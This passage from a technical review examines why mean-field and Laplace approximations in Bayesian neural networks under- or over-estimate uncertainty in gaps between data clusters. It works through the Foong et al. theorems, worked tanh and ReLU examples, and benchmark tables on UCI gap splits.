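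### Why the weights must vary together

The output of a ReLU network with one input is a chain of straight segments. A hidden unit with input weight $U$ and bias $v$ puts a kink at $x=-v/U$. If there are no data in a gap, the kink could be anywhere in it, and each position gives different predictions there. Foong and colleagues build their explanation on a network with two such units:

$$y(x) = W_1\,\text{ReLU}(U_1x+v_1) + W_2\,\text{ReLU}(U_2x+v_2) + b .$$

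With all four weights positive, the output is flat up to the first kink, rises after it and rises more steeply after the second. Suppose there are many observations at $(x_1,y_1)$, to the left of both kinks, and many at $(x_2,y_2)$, to the right of both. Fitting them requires

$$b \approx y_1, \qquad W_1\,(U_1x_2+v_1) + W_2\,(U_2x_2+v_2) \approx y_2 - y_1 .$$

The second equation constrains six parameters at once, so it has many solutions, with the kinks in different places.

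For example, let the observations be at $(-1,0)$ and $(1,1)$, and take $U_1=U_2=1$, $W_1=W_2=0.4$, $v_1=0.5$ and $v_2=b=0$. The kinks are at −0.5 and 0, and the network passes through both points. Lowering $v_2$ to −0.5 moves the second kink to 0.5 and reduces the output at $x=1$ to 0.8. Raising $W_2$ to 0.8 restores the fit. With both changes, the prediction at $x=0.5$ falls from 0.6 to 0.4.

In a posterior that includes both networks but few that miss the data, $W_2$ must rise when $v_2$ falls. A mean-field posterior can't represent this dependence. Any spread it gives $v_2$ carries over to the fit at $x=1$, so it must either fit the data badly or keep the spread tiny. According to Foong and colleagues, mean-field variational inference in practice switches off some hidden units, leaving fewer weights whose variances it has to shrink towards zero to fit the data.

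Miani builds a Gaussian posterior with variance 1 along every direction in weight space that leaves the training outputs unchanged to first order, and variance 0 along all the others.

### Independent output weights give a convex variance

The two-kink example shows why independence is awkward. Foong and colleagues also prove, for a simplified network, that independence rules out in-between uncertainty altogether. They fix the input weights of a network with one hidden layer, so each hidden unit computes a fixed feature $\phi_i(x) = \text{ReLU}(u_i^\top x + v_i)$. Only the output weights $W_i$ and the output bias $b$ are random, and they are all independent. The variances then add:

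$$\operatorname{Var}[f(x)] = \sum_i \operatorname{Var}[W_i]\,\phi_i(x)^2 + \operatorname{Var}[b].$$

The square of a ReLU is zero on one side and a parabola on the other, so it is convex. Its argument $u_i^\top x+v_i$ is affine in $x$, which preserves convexity, and so does adding terms with non-negative coefficients. The variance is therefore convex in the input. On a line segment, a convex function never exceeds the larger of its two end values, so the error bars in a gap can't be wider than those at the wider of its two edges. The proof requires only independence and finite variances, so the weights need not be Gaussian.

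Correlated weights add cross terms $2\operatorname{Cov}[W_i,W_j]\,\phi_i(x)\phi_j(x)$ to the output variance, and these can be negative. For example, suppose the features are $\text{ReLU}(x+1)$ and $\text{ReLU}(x)$, with data at $x=-1$ and $x=1$. Adding $\delta$ to the first output weight and $-2\delta$ to the second changes the function by $\delta(1-|x|)$ between the two points, which is zero at the data and $\delta$ at the midpoint. If $\delta$ has standard deviation $s$, then so does the output at $x=0$. If the two weights have the same individual variances but are independent, the standard deviation of the output is 0 at $x=-1$, $s$ at $x=0$ and about $2.8s$ at $x=1$, where the network should fit an observation.

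To test whether fixing the input weights matters, Foong and colleagues trained three ReLU networks on one-dimensional data with a gap. The first had fixed features and independent output weights, so its variance was necessarily convex. The second had random input weights as well, with a mean-field distribution over all parameters, and its variance was still convex. The third had fixed features but a full covariance matrix over the output weights, and its variance rose in the gap.

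The shape of the activation function also affects in-between uncertainty. The square of tanh levels off on both sides of its minimum, so it is not convex. But along any line segment, each hidden unit contributes no more variance in the interior than at one of the ends. With independent output weights over fixed tanh features, the variance inside a gap is therefore at most the sum of the variances at its two edges. This limit does not apply to radial basis functions, which respond only near a centre. Foong and colleagues point to an earlier mean-field network with radial basis functions that does appear to show in-between uncertainty.

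### Three theorems about shallow and deeper networks

Foong, Burt and colleagues replace the simplified network with the one people actually use, in which every weight is random. Their first theorem concerns a fully connected ReLU network with one hidden layer and an independent Gaussian for each parameter. Let $r$ be a point on the segment between inputs $p$ and $q$. Then

$$\operatorname{Var}[f(r)] \le \operatorname{Var}[f(p)] + \operatorname{Var}[f(q)]$$

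provided that either of these conditions holds:

- the segment passes through the origin, and $r$ is closer to the origin than both $p$ and $q$;
- the segment crosses a plane $x_d=0$ at a right angle, and $r$ is closer to that plane than both $p$ and $q$.

If the output's standard deviation is 0.03 at both ends, it can't exceed 0.042 at $r$. This bound is slightly weaker than convexity but still rules out a substantial increase in uncertainty.

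The proof splits the variance with the law of total variance, where $\theta_{\text{in}}$ stands for the input weights and biases:

$$\operatorname{Var}[f(x)] = \mathbb{E}\bigl[\operatorname{Var}[f(x)\mid\theta_{\text{in}}]\bigr] + \operatorname{Var}\bigl[\mathbb{E}[f(x)\mid\theta_{\text{in}}]\bigr].$$

For fixed input weights, the inner variance in the first term is convex, as above, and averaging over those weights keeps it convex. The second term is a sum over hidden units, $\sum_i \mathbb{E}[W_i]^2\operatorname{Var}[\text{ReLU}(a_i(x))]$, where $a_i$ is the unit's input. Each unit's variance grows as $x$ moves away from the origin in the direction that tends to activate the unit, and at any point in that direction it is at least as large as at the mirror-image point. A unit therefore contributes no more at $r$ than at one of the two ends, and summing over units gives the bound. The origin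 is special because, when an input weight $u$ and bias $v$ are independent, $ux+v$ has variance $\sigma_u^2x^2+\sigma_v^2$, which is smallest at $x=0$.

The second theorem covers Monte Carlo dropout, which produces a spread of predictions by randomly switching off hidden units. If the inputs are never dropped, the input weights are fixed and the output weights of different units are independent. This matches the simplified network, so the variance is convex along every line in input space.

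Neither result depends on the data, the prior or the optimiser. To illustrate this, Foong, Burt and colleagues trained networks with 50 hidden units directly to reproduce a variance function with a hump in the middle. In both families, the fitted variance was too low near the origin and too high away from it.

The first theorem applies to Laplace posteriors with a diagonal covariance if one predicts by sampling. For a ReLU network with one hidden layer, the same bound holds for linearised predictions. With a diagonal covariance, the linearised variance is a sum of squared derivatives, each multiplied by the variance of one weight. A hidden unit that is active at $r$ must also be active at $p$ or $q$, and under either condition above, no coordinate of $r$ is larger in absolute value than the same coordinate of either $p$ or $q$. Each term at $r$ is therefore at most the sum of the corresponding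 terms at $p$ and $q$.

The third theorem shows that this limit does not apply to deeper networks. Given any continuous function $g$ and any continuous non-negative function $h$ on a closed, bounded region, there is a ReLU network with two hidden layers and a mean-field Gaussian posterior for which the mean and variance of the output are as close as desired to $g$ and $h$, respectively, everywhere in the region. The same holds for dropout, provided the inputs are not dropped.

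In the construction for the Gaussian case, the first layers are nearly deterministic. One unit in the second hidden layer computes $g$, shifted to be non-negative, and another computes $\sqrt{h}$. The output weight of the second unit has mean 0 and variance 1, so this unit adds $h(x)$ to the variance without changing the mean. A single random weight can therefore produce in-between uncertainty if it multiplies a feature that is small at the data and large in the gap. A second hidden layer can build such a feature, which a single ReLU of a linear function can't represent.

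### Whether deep mean-field networks use this freedom

The third theorem guarantees that a good mean-field posterior exists in a sufficiently wide network with two hidden layers, but not that training will find it. Foong, Burt and colleagues measured the overconfidence ratio at 300 points on the line joining two clusters, using the limiting Gaussian process as the reference. Mean-field variational inference and dropout often had error bars ten times too narrow between the clusters and somewhat too wide at them, and adding layers did not fix this. When they started the optimisation from mean-field distributions that already showed in-between uncertainty, further training on the usual variational objective removed it, so the objective must be at least part of the cause.

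Farquhar, Smith and Gal (2020) are more hopeful, arguing in *Liberty or Depth* that depth creates the correlations that the weights lack. If a linear network multiplies its input by three weight matrices with independent entries, the entries of the product can all be correlated because they share factors. They also prove that two hidden layers are enough for a mean-field network to match the entire predictive density of a regression model, not just its mean and variance. The proof needs arbitrarily wide layers, and they state that it does not show variational inference will find such a solution.

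*Wide Mean-Field Bayesian Neural Networks Ignore the Data* (2022) reports that variational training makes these networks ignore the data as they grow wider, so width may itself be a problem. An existence proof that requires unlimited width is weak evidence about what training will produce.

To examine posteriors directly, Farquhar and colleagues ran HMC on networks with about 1,000 parameters, trained on a two-class toy problem. They fitted two Gaussians to a single peak of the posterior, one with full covariance and one with independent weights. The independent Gaussian fitted much worse in shallow networks, but the difference shrank quickly with depth. However, they compared the fits using distances between distributions over weights, and error bars in a gap in the data may depend on a few directions in weight space that contribute little to such a distance.

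A better test, from Farquhar, uses 750 noisy points from a sine wave on each side of a gap and mean-field networks with 100 units per layer. The one-layer network showed little in-between uncertainty. The three-layer network showed a good deal, though less than HMC did. Farquhar also searched over temperatures, which rebalance the prior against the data, while Foong, Burt and colleagues left temperature out. The two results are therefore compatible. A deep mean-field network can widen its error bars in a gap, but it needs suitable settings and still shows less uncertainty there than the exact posterior.

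Farquhar also objects to the scope of the first theorem. The theorem covers only regression, and shifting or rotating the inputs changes which segments it covers. For a box around the origin, the bound is the sum of the variances at all its corners. A ten-dimensional box has 1,024 corners, so the variance inside could be 1,024 times the average at the corners. On a single line through the origin, the bound still has two terms in any number of dimensions, but data are less likely to lie at both ends of such a line when there are more dimensions.

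Foong, Burt and colleagues find that the problem extends beyond the lines their theorem covers. They tested active learning, which repeatedly labels the point with the highest predictive variance and adds it to the training set, on a naval propulsion dataset with 14 inputs. After 50 points had been added, the Gaussian process had a test error of 0.04, compared with 0.12 when the points were chosen at random. Mean-field variational inference with one hidden layer had an error of 0.94 with active learning, close to the score of about 1 from always predicting the average, and 0.15 with random points. Active learning with this network had selected no points from the clusters nearest the centre of the data. With four hidden layers, active learning did about as well as random selection, with errors of 0.31 and 0.32. Farquhar warns that active learning brings difficulties unrelated to the quality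 of the posterior, but an explanation based on those difficulties would also have to account for why the same procedure helped the Gaussian process so much.

### A linear model whose variance rises in a gap

Linearised Laplace with a full covariance does not need depth to express in-between uncertainty. The linearised network is a linear regression, but its features are the entries of its Jacobian, which are curved functions of the input. The straight line above, which was most certain in the middle of its gap, had only the features 1 and $x$.

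A network with three weights is enough to show the effect. Let $f(x) = v\tanh(wx+b)$, with fitted values $v=w=1$ and $b=0$. As before, there are ten observations at each of $x=-2$ and $x=2$, the noise standard deviation is 0.1 and each weight has prior variance 1. (No set of targets would make these round values the exact MAP estimate, but once the point of expansion is fixed, the targets do not affect the covariance.) The Jacobian is

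$$J(x) = \bigl(\tanh x,\;\; x\,\text{sech}^2x,\;\; \text{sech}^2x\bigr),$$

where $\text{sech}^2x = 1-\tanh^2x$ is a bump with height 1 at zero. At the data the bump has almost vanished, and $J(\pm2) = (\pm0.964, \pm0.141, 0.071)$. Summing over the twenty points and adding the prior gives the precision matrix, the inverse of the covariance:

$$\Sigma^{-1} = \begin{pmatrix} 1859.7 & 272.4 & 0\\ 272.4 & 40.9 & 0\\ 0 & 0 & 11.0\end{pmatrix}.$$

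At the midpoint the Jacobian is $(0,0,1)$, so only the bias $b$ contributes to the output variance. Its variance is $1/10.98 = 0.091$, which gives a standard deviation of 0.30. The data constrain $b$ only weakly because the tanh is nearly flat at $x=\pm2$, so shifting the curve sideways hardly changes the fit. At the midpoint, where the curve is steepest, the same shift changes the output about fourteen times as much.

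In the straight-line model, the Jacobian at the midpoint is the average of the Jacobians at the two clusters, so averaging the observations determines the prediction. Here the average of the two cluster Jacobians is $(0,0,0.071)$. Multiplying it by about 14 gives $(0,0,1)$ but also scales the noise by the same factor.

At $x=1$ there is a second source of uncertainty. Raising $w$ from 1 to 1.1 while lowering $v$ to 0.985 makes the curve steeper and slightly less tall, which changes the output by only 0.003 at $x=2$ but by 0.027 at $x=1$. The posterior allows such combined changes, and the correlation between $v$ and $w$ is −0.99. The standard deviation is 0.33 at $x=1$, compared with 0.03 at the data.

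The table gives the standard deviation of the linearised output, without observation noise, for the full covariance and three alternatives. The values are the same for negative $x$.

| Covariance of the weights | $x=0$ | $x=0.6$ | $x=1$ | $x=2$ (data) | $x\to\infty$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full | 0.30 | 0.41 | 0.33 | 0.03 | 0.15 |
| Inverse of the precision's diagonal | 0.30 | 0.23 | 0.14 | 0.04 | 0.02 |
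| Diagonal of the full covariance | 0.30 | 0.48 | 0.45 | 0.20 | 0.15 |
| Only directions that leave the fit unchanged | 0 | 0.34 | 0.31 | 0 | 0.15 |

Keeping only the diagonal of the precision matrix cuts the value at $x=1$ from 0.33 to 0.14. This treats each weight as if all the others were known, so it ignores the trade-off between $v$ and $w$. Keeping each weight's variance from the full covariance and dropping only the correlations leaves the error bars wide in the gap, but makes those at the data more than six times too wide. The two-kink argument predicts that a mean-field posterior will have one of these two problems.

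Neither diagonal version changes the value at the midpoint, because $b$ is uncorrelated with the other two weights and its feature is already a bump. So a diagonal covariance does not rule out in-between uncertainty in a tanh network, but it nearly does in a ReLU network with one hidden layer.

The last row is Miani's construction applied to this network. It assigns no uncertainty at the midpoint because the data inform $b$ to some extent and the method then treats it as fixed. With only three weights, the network has just one direction in weight space that leaves the fit unchanged. A large network has many such directions, so its variance is much less likely to be exactly zero in the middle of a gap.

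The right-hand column shows that linearised Laplace can treat extrapolation very differently. Far from the data, the tanh saturates, so only the uncertainty in its height $v$ remains and the standard deviation levels off at 0.15. The network is therefore less certain at $x=1$, between the two clusters of data, than at $x=1000$. The saturating activation function causes the lower uncertainty at $x=1000$, which nothing in the data supports.

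As in the earlier two-weight network, compensating changes in $v$ and $w$ preserve the fit only when they are small. Lowering $w$ by one posterior standard deviation, 0.99, almost flattens the curve, and the original network then fits the data poorly.

### Why ReLU networks give error bars that jump

The tanh features change smoothly with $x$. In a ReLU network some of them do not. For one unit $f(x) = v\,\text{ReLU}(wx+b)$, the Jacobian is

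$$J(x) = \begin{cases}(wx+b,\;\; vx,\;\; v) & \text{if } wx+b>0,\\ (0,\,0,\,0) & \text{if } wx+b<0.\end{cases}$$

The network's output and its derivative with respect to $v$ are continuous at the kink, but the derivative with respect to $b$ jumps from 0 to $v$, and the derivative with respect to $w$ jumps from 0 to $vx$. The predictive variance $J\Sigma J^\top$ therefore jumps as well.

With the same inputs, noise, prior and fitted values as in the tanh example, the standard deviation is 0 to the left of the kink at $x=0$. It jumps to 0.94 immediately to the right, then falls to 0.47 at $x=1$ and 0.03 at $x=2$. Adding an output bias would raise the standard deviation on the left to about 0.03 but would not remove the jump.

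In the original network, changing the bias $b$ moves the kink sideways and the function remains continuous. Averaging over many kink positions gives smooth error bars. The linearised model keeps the kink where it was at the fitted weights. Changing the bias by $\delta$ then adds a vertical step of $v\delta$ at that point, so functions sampled from this model are discontinuous.

A network with one input and 50 hidden ReLU units can have up to 50 such jumps. Near the training points the jumps must be small, because the data keep the variance low on both sides of a kink. In a gap the data don't constrain the variance this way, so the jumps are largest where in-between uncertainty matters most. Foong and colleagues observed these discontinuities in their one-dimensional test and used tanh for their linearised Laplace experiments.

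*Scale-Invariant Empirical-Bayes Laplace Approximation for ReLU Networks* addresses a further problem with ReLU networks. Doubling a hidden unit's input weights and bias and halving its output weights leaves the network's function unchanged but changes the linearised error bars, because the prior still gives every weight the same variance.

Placing the Gaussian over only the output weights removes the jumps, because the hidden units' outputs are continuous in $x$. But the kinks then stay fixed, so the error bars don't include uncertainty about where in the gap the kinks should be.

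## The Foong et al. experiments on gaps in the data

Foong and colleagues tested linearised Laplace first on a small artificial dataset with one input, so that a plot could show the error bars, and then on nine real datasets with gaps they created. They presented both tests at a workshop of the 2019 International Conference on Machine Learning. Their main target was mean-field variational inference (VI), then among the strongest methods on the usual regression benchmarks. They included sampled Laplace in their tables but discussed it little.

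### Two clusters on a sine wave

The one-dimensional data are noisy observations of a sine wave, with inputs in two clusters and nothing between them. The network has one hidden layer of 50 tanh units. Foong and colleagues set the noise standard deviation to its true value, 0.1, so no method had to estimate it. The prior standard deviation is 1 for each bias, 4 for each input weight and about 0.57 for each output weight.

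Foong et al. plotted the mean and two standard deviations of the network's output, without observation noise, for four methods. HMC was the reference, with samples from 20,000 iterations after a warm-up of 10,000. Its error bars were narrow at the clusters and wide between them, as were those of linearised Laplace. Mean-field VI gave error bars of similar size in both places, although it used the same kind of network and prior.

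The fourth method, full-covariance VI, also places a single Gaussian with a full covariance matrix over the weights, but unlike Laplace, it finds the mean and covariance by optimising the variational objective. Its error bars widened in the middle but were slightly too wide at the data. Foong and colleagues also wrote in their talk slides that it was difficult to optimise and still overconfident between the clusters. A method can therefore use a covariance matrix capable of expressing in-between uncertainty and still underestimate that uncertainty after fitting.

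Foong et al. left sampled Laplace off the plot because its error bars filled the whole figure. Its uncertainty is as high at the observations as in the gap, so the method fails the easier half of the test, which is to give low uncertainty at the observations. The omission also means that the plot does not directly compare the two Laplace predictions.

Foong and colleagues repeated the test with ReLU units and added the limiting Gaussian process as a second reference. The linearised error bars had jumps with ReLU, so they used only tanh for Laplace on the real datasets.

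### How the gap splits work

The nine real datasets come from the UCI repository, a public collection that many papers on Bayesian neural networks use. The targets include Boston house prices, concrete strength, the energy needs of buildings, the wear of a ship's gas turbine and the resistance of yacht hulls.

The standard test sets are random samples of the whole dataset. Most test points therefore lie among training points, so a method can score well with the same error bars everywhere. To create a gap, Foong and colleagues sorted the data by one input, held out the middle third as the test set and trained on the outer two thirds. They repeated this for every input and reported the average score. The wine dataset, for example, has eleven inputs and so eleven gap splits.

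In their talk, Foong and colleagues said that a good method should do well on the standard splits, which shows that it can fit the data, and should not fail catastrophically on the gap splits. The first requirement is needed because a method with huge error bars everywhere would pass the second.

All networks had one or two hidden layers of 50 units, and Foong et al. scaled the inputs and targets to zero mean and unit variance. They chose the hyperparameters using a validation set of 10% of the training data, then retrained on all the training data. For Laplace, they searched over two prior standard deviations (1 and 2), two learning rates and four training lengths from 40 to 400 epochs. They learned the noise level by maximum likelihood. The validation points came from the same outer regions as the training points, so this procedure could not adapt the error bars to the gap.

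The MAP baseline is an ordinary trained network whose error bars come only from the learned noise. It had its own hyperparameter search, with at most 100 epochs, so the linearised prediction is not centred on exactly the same network. Their scores therefore differ because of training as well as the added variance.

### Linearised and sampled Laplace on both splits

The tables give average test log-likelihoods in nats, where higher is better. MAP and mean-field VI are included for scale, in their versions with one hidden layer of tanh units. On the standard splits the results were:

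| Dataset | Linearised, 1 layer | Sampled, 1 layer | Linearised, 2 layers | Sampled, 2 layers | MAP | Mean-field VI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Boston | −2.57 | −2.85 | −2.40 | −2.82 | −2.69 | −2.61 |
| Concrete | −3.05 | −3.27 | −3.07 | −3.29 | −3.22 | −3.12 |
| Energy | −0.82 | −2.77 | −0.65 | −2.67 | −1.12 | −0.82 |
| Kin8nm | 1.23 | 1.15 | 1.29 | 1.26 | 1.15 | 1.10 |
| Naval | 6.40 | 3.19 | 6.29 | 3.80 | 5.48 | 5.79 |
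| Power | −2.83 | −3.41 | −2.79 | −3.23 | −2.85 | −2.86 |
| Protein | −2.89 | −2.90 | −2.79 | −2.79 | −2.92 | −2.93 |
| Wine | −0.97 | −1.01 | −0.98 | −1.07 | −0.99 | −0.97 |
| Yacht | −1.01 | −3.75 | −0.92 | −3.63 | −2.51 | −1.32 |

On the gap splits they were as follows, with standard errors across splits:

| Dataset | Linearised, 1 layer | Sampled, 1 layer | Linearised, 2 layers | Sampled, 2 layers | MAP | Mean-field VI |
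|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Boston | −2.79 ± 0.05 | −3.03 ± 0.03 | −2.75 ± 0.05 | −3.01 ± 0.05 | −2.90 ± 0.06 | −2.88 ± 0.10 |
| Concrete | −3.53 ± 0.07 | −3.67 ± 0.07 | −3.43 ± 0.03 | −3.62 ± 0.04 | −3.64 ± 0.05 | −3.64 ± 0.10 |
| Energy | −6.49 ± 2.81 | −14.08 ± 7.03 | −6.34 ± 3.49 | −17.17 ± 8.88 | −104.53 ± 61.60 | −100.16 ± 59.45 |
| Kin8nm | 1.14 ± 0.02 | 1.06 ± 0.02 | 1.22 ± 0.02 | 1.20 ± 0.04 | 1.09 ± 0.03 | 1.01 ± 0.02 |
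| Naval | −15.66 ± 4.26 | 2.20 ± 0.14 | −20.76 ± 6.05 | −51.99 ± 13.75 | −260.25 ± 47.20 | −385.33 ± 82.47 |
| Power | −2.89 ± 0.02 | −3.45 ± 0.03 | −2.90 ± 0.02 | −3.36 ± 0.04 | −2.89 ± 0.02 | −2.88 ± 0.02 |
| Protein | −3.09 ± 0.03 | −3.08 ± 0.02 | −3.13 ± 0.05 | −3.11 ± 0.05 | −3.08 ± 0.02 | −3.08 ± 0.02 |
| Wine | −0.96 ± 0.01 | −1.00 ± 0.01 | −1.01 ± 0.04 | −1.12 ± 0.08 | −0.97 ± 0.01 | −0.96 ± 0.01 |
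| Yacht | −1.33 ± 0.15 | −3.95 ± 0.17 | −1.45 ± 0.15 | −3.61 ± 0.06 | −2.63 ± 0.21 | −1.77 ± 0.07 |

On the standard splits, linearised Laplace has the higher mean on all nine datasets with one hidden layer. With two layers, it has the higher mean on eight, and the methods tie on the ninth, protein. Foong and colleagues found this surprising because linearising adds an approximation. On the gap splits, linearised Laplace has the higher mean on seven of the nine datasets with one layer and on eight with two.

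Those last two counts are weaker evidence about gaps than they seem, because on seven of the datasets (all except energy and naval) the one-layer advantage of linearised over sampled Laplace is almost the same on standard and gap splits. The advantage is 2.74 nats on the standard splits and 2.62 on the gap splits for yacht, and 0.58 and 0.56 for power. Sampled Laplace does worse on these datasets because it fits badly everywhere, and the gap adds almost nothing to its disadvantage.

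The MAP network's results also indicate that these gaps gave little reason for wider error bars. The network has no uncertainty about its weights, yet on those seven datasets it loses at most 0.42 nats when tested on a gap instead of random points, and on wine it gains slightly.

This leaves energy and naval, where the MAP score falls by about 100 and 270 nats respectively. The paper's case against mean-field VI depends on the same two datasets. Foong and colleagues compared mean-field VI with linearised Laplace split by split, and once they removed these two datasets, the average difference was at most 0.02 nats.

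That comparison also used a tanh network for linearised Laplace but a ReLU network for mean-field VI, and the activation affects the scores considerably. On naval, mean-field VI scored −1,962 with one layer of ReLU units and −385 with tanh. On energy, ReLU did better, with −42 against −100. Linearised Laplace is far ahead on naval whichever activation mean-field VI uses.

The scores were also computed differently. Linearised Laplace has a closed-form density, whereas the scores for sampled Laplace and both kinds of VI are estimates from 100 draws of the weights. The logarithm of such an estimate is too low on average, and much too low when the target lies outside the sampled predictions. Suppose the sampled outputs have the same standard deviation as the noise, and the target is 60 standard deviations away. The exact log-likelihood, in units of that standard deviation, is about −900, but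 100 draws would typically give about −1,660. Mean-field VI is grossly overconfident on either figure, but some of the most extreme scores are partly due to the estimator.

### Energy and naval

On the energy dataset, linearised Laplace leads sampled Laplace by 7.6 nats with one layer and 10.8 with two. Each lead is only about one standard error of the difference, if the two scores are treated as independent. Both methods ran on the same eight splits, so a paired comparison might be more decisive, but the paper doesn't include one for these two methods. The splits also share most of their data, so the standard errors are too small.

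The one clear result on the Naval dataset is unfavourable to linearised Laplace. With one hidden layer, linearised Laplace falls from 6.40 nats on the standard splits to −15.66 on the gap splits, while sampled Laplace falls only from 3.19 to 2.20. The difference between the two methods on the gap splits is 17.9 nats, more than four standard errors.

Sampled Laplace scores higher here because its error bars were already very wide. Its deficit of 3.2 nats to linearised Laplace on the standard splits corresponds to error bars about forty times too wide, if the linearised error bars there have about the right width and both methods have the same mean. Bars that wide will cover almost any error in a gap. Foong et al. similarly called the good gap scores of full-covariance VI unsurprising because that method underfits. With tanh units, full-covariance VI scored 2.18 on the naval gaps, almost the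 same as sampled Laplace.

The target in naval is a decay coefficient that varies over a range of at most 0.05. A flat distribution over that range, which ignores the inputs, has a density of at least 20 at every test point and so scores at least 3.0 nats, compared with the 2.20 above. Every method in the paper does worse than the flat distribution on the naval gaps. Even on the standard splits, the flat distribution comes close to the score of sampled Laplace.

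With two hidden layers, the order reverses. Linearised Laplace scores −20.76 and sampled Laplace −51.99, a gap of 31 nats, or about two standard errors. Adding the second layer lowers sampled Laplace's score by 54 nats on this dataset, and Foong and colleagues do not discuss why. Using only 100 samples may contribute, since samples spread over a very wide range can all miss the target by many noise standard deviations.

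Foong and colleagues concluded that linearised Laplace was the only method that did well on the standard splits without a catastrophic result on the gap splits. This ranking is fair, because the methods that beat it on the naval gaps had fitted the ordinary data poorly. But its score of −15.66 there is bad in absolute terms. If every error were 0.02, that score would mean the error bars were about six times too narrow, and the MAP score of −260 would mean they were about 23 times too narrow. On this rough conversion, linearising widened the error bars in the right place, but by less than a quarter of what the errors required.

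### Whether the results show calibration

Foong et al. state in their abstract that mean-field VI fails to give calibrated uncertainty estimates between separated regions of data. They claim only that linearised Laplace handles in-between uncertainty much better in small networks. The experiments did not test whether linearised Laplace is calibrated in these gaps, though readers could easily infer that it is from the two claims together.

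Foong and colleagues did not report the coverage of, say, the 95% intervals in each gap, which would be the direct check. Their evidence is the log-likelihood, which also depends on how accurate the predictions are, and a visual resemblance to HMC on one small dataset.

A later paper, *Self-Supervised Laplace Approximation for Bayesian Uncertainty Quantification*, measured the coverage of Laplace intervals, though not in gaps alone. In one experiment, the inputs came from three clusters centred at −4, 0 and 4, and the noise varied with the input. The standard Laplace intervals were too wide. The 95% and 90% intervals contained every test point, and the 50% intervals contained 68%. On eight real datasets, with a Gaussian over the last layer only, the 95% intervals contained every test point in seven cases and 91% in the eighth, liver disorders. These overall figures can hide low coverage in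 a gap.

Log-likelihood and calibration measures can also rank methods differently. *Depth Uncertainty in Neural Networks* (2020) proposes averaging the predictions of networks of different depths. In its experiments on the standard splits, mean-field VI, the method that failed badly on the naval gaps, had the best calibration by one measure and tied with dropout for best by another. The paper also used the gap splits, on which all its methods tended to predict worse, but it did not test Laplace.

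HMC may not be a reliable reference on every dataset. *ELBOing Stein* (Rønning, Nalisnick and colleagues, 2025) used the No-U-Turn Sampler, a version of HMC that tunes its own path lengths, as the reference on real data. Its gap splits held out the middle tenth of the points along each input instead of the middle third. The sampler had the best or equal best score on most datasets, but on naval its average negative log-likelihood, for which lower is better, rose from −3.2 on the standard splits to about 1,095 on the gap splits. Its root-mean-square error on those gap splits was 0.7, for a target that varies by no more than 0.05. Errors that large suggest that the sampler had not converged on some splits, so its results on naval are weak evidence about the exact posterior and a poor standard for judging other methods.

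Wizgall, Tirpitz and colleagues (2026), in *A Ground-Truth Framework for Uncertainty Disentanglement with Posterior Risk*, make a more basic objection to indirect tests. They argue that success on a proxy task, such as detecting unfamiliar inputs, does not establish that an uncertainty estimate is correct. They also separate two things that an error bar should cover. Take all the functions that remain plausible given the data, under the process that really generated them. For squared error, the expected error of a prediction $\hat f(x)$ beyond the noise is

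$$\operatorname{Var}\bigl[f(x)\mid\mathcal{D}\bigr] + \bigl(\mathbb{E}[f(x)\mid\mathcal{D}] - \hat f(x)\bigr)^2 .$$

The first term is the spread of the plausible functions. The second is the distance between their average and the prediction the user makes. Most of the 17 methods that Wizgall and colleagues tested tracked the first term more closely than the sum of the two.

The distinction matters for linearised Laplace because its prediction is always that of the MAP network. The formula $J\Sigma J^\top$ estimates the spread around that prediction but does not account for the MAP network being far from the posterior average, which it may well be in a wide gap. Their framework uses real inputs and artificial targets drawn from a known process, so both terms can be computed. It includes two scenarios for how well the training data cover the input space.

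### Later regression tests on gaps

Within months, Ober and Rasmussen (2019) published the first follow-up, *Benchmarking the Neural Linear Model for Regression*, which used the same splits. They studied networks in which only the last layer is Bayesian. Inference over the last-layer weights is exact given the earlier layers, the noise level and the prior variance. In one version, they kept the hidden layers of a trained MAP network and replaced the last layer with Bayesian linear regression. This is close to linearised Laplace with a Gaussian over the last layer, except that they averaged over the noise level and prior variance instead of fixing them.

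Their MAP baseline turned out to be as informative as the Bayesian models. They tuned it with Bayesian optimisation, an automated search that uses earlier trials to choose the next settings, over the weight decay, separate learning rates for the weights and the noise, and the training length. Its scores on the two difficult datasets were much higher than those of the MAP networks in the 2019 experiments:

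| Method | Energy, 1 layer | Energy, 2 layers | Naval, 1 layer | Naval, 2 layers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MAP, ReLU (Foong and colleagues) | −67.81 | −37.51 | −885.51 | −742.49 |
| MAP, ReLU, tuned (Ober and Rasmussen) | −4.06 | −6.55 | −12.06 | −61.22 |
| Same network, Bayesian last layer (Ober and Rasmussen) | −3.85 | −5.89 | −7.43 | −41.73 |
| Linearised Laplace, tanh (Foong and colleagues) | −6.49 | −6.34 | −15.66 | −20.76 |

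With one hidden layer, a tuned network with no weight uncertainty did at least as well as linearised Laplace on both datasets. This shows that much of the difference between MAP and linearised Laplace in the original experiments came from how the MAP network was trained. The differences between the tuned network and linearised Laplace are within the standard errors, so they do not show that the tuned network is better. One plausible reason for the improvement from tuning is a larger learned noise level, which would raise the gap score a lot and lower the score on the standard splits a little. The tuned one-layer network did score lower on the standard naval splits, at 5.19 against 5.75 for the untuned one.

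Ober and Rasmussen still described the naval and energy results of their MAP models as catastrophic, in agreement with the earlier paper. The models' point predictions on naval were also poor. The two-layer MAP networks had a root-mean-square error of 0.03 in the gaps, whereas always guessing the midpoint of the target's range would give an error of at most 0.025. The gap score on this dataset therefore measures how a method handles useless predictions.

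Making the last layer Bayesian helped modestly on both datasets. The best model on the naval gaps also placed a distribution over the noise level and trained the hidden layers to maximise the marginal likelihood, the constant $Z$ from the Laplace method. It scored −1.17 with one layer and −2.29 with two.

However, training by marginal likelihood did not reliably help. A related version optimised the noise level along with the weights and penalised large weights. On the standard naval splits it was among the best, scoring 8.24 with one layer and 8.58 with two, but on the gap splits it was the worst, scoring −716 and −12,295. Choosing a method by its standard scores alone could therefore favour one that performs badly in the gaps.

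Their one-dimensional example suggests that a more Bayesian treatment does not necessarily increase in-between uncertainty. They sampled a cubic function on two intervals, from −4 to −2 and from 2 to 4, and trained networks with two hidden layers. The MAP network with a Bayesian last layer seemed to handle the gap worse than the plain MAP network, although it was better at the edges.

Daxberger and colleagues kept the linearised prediction and varied how many weights were treated as random. In a one-dimensional test with two clusters of data and about 2,600 weights, a full covariance over all weights gave wide error bars in the gap between the clusters. A diagonal covariance and a last-layer Gaussian retained less of that uncertainty. A full covariance over a well-chosen few per cent of the weights retained more than either of them. All versions made the same mean prediction, so the differences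 came from the covariance alone.

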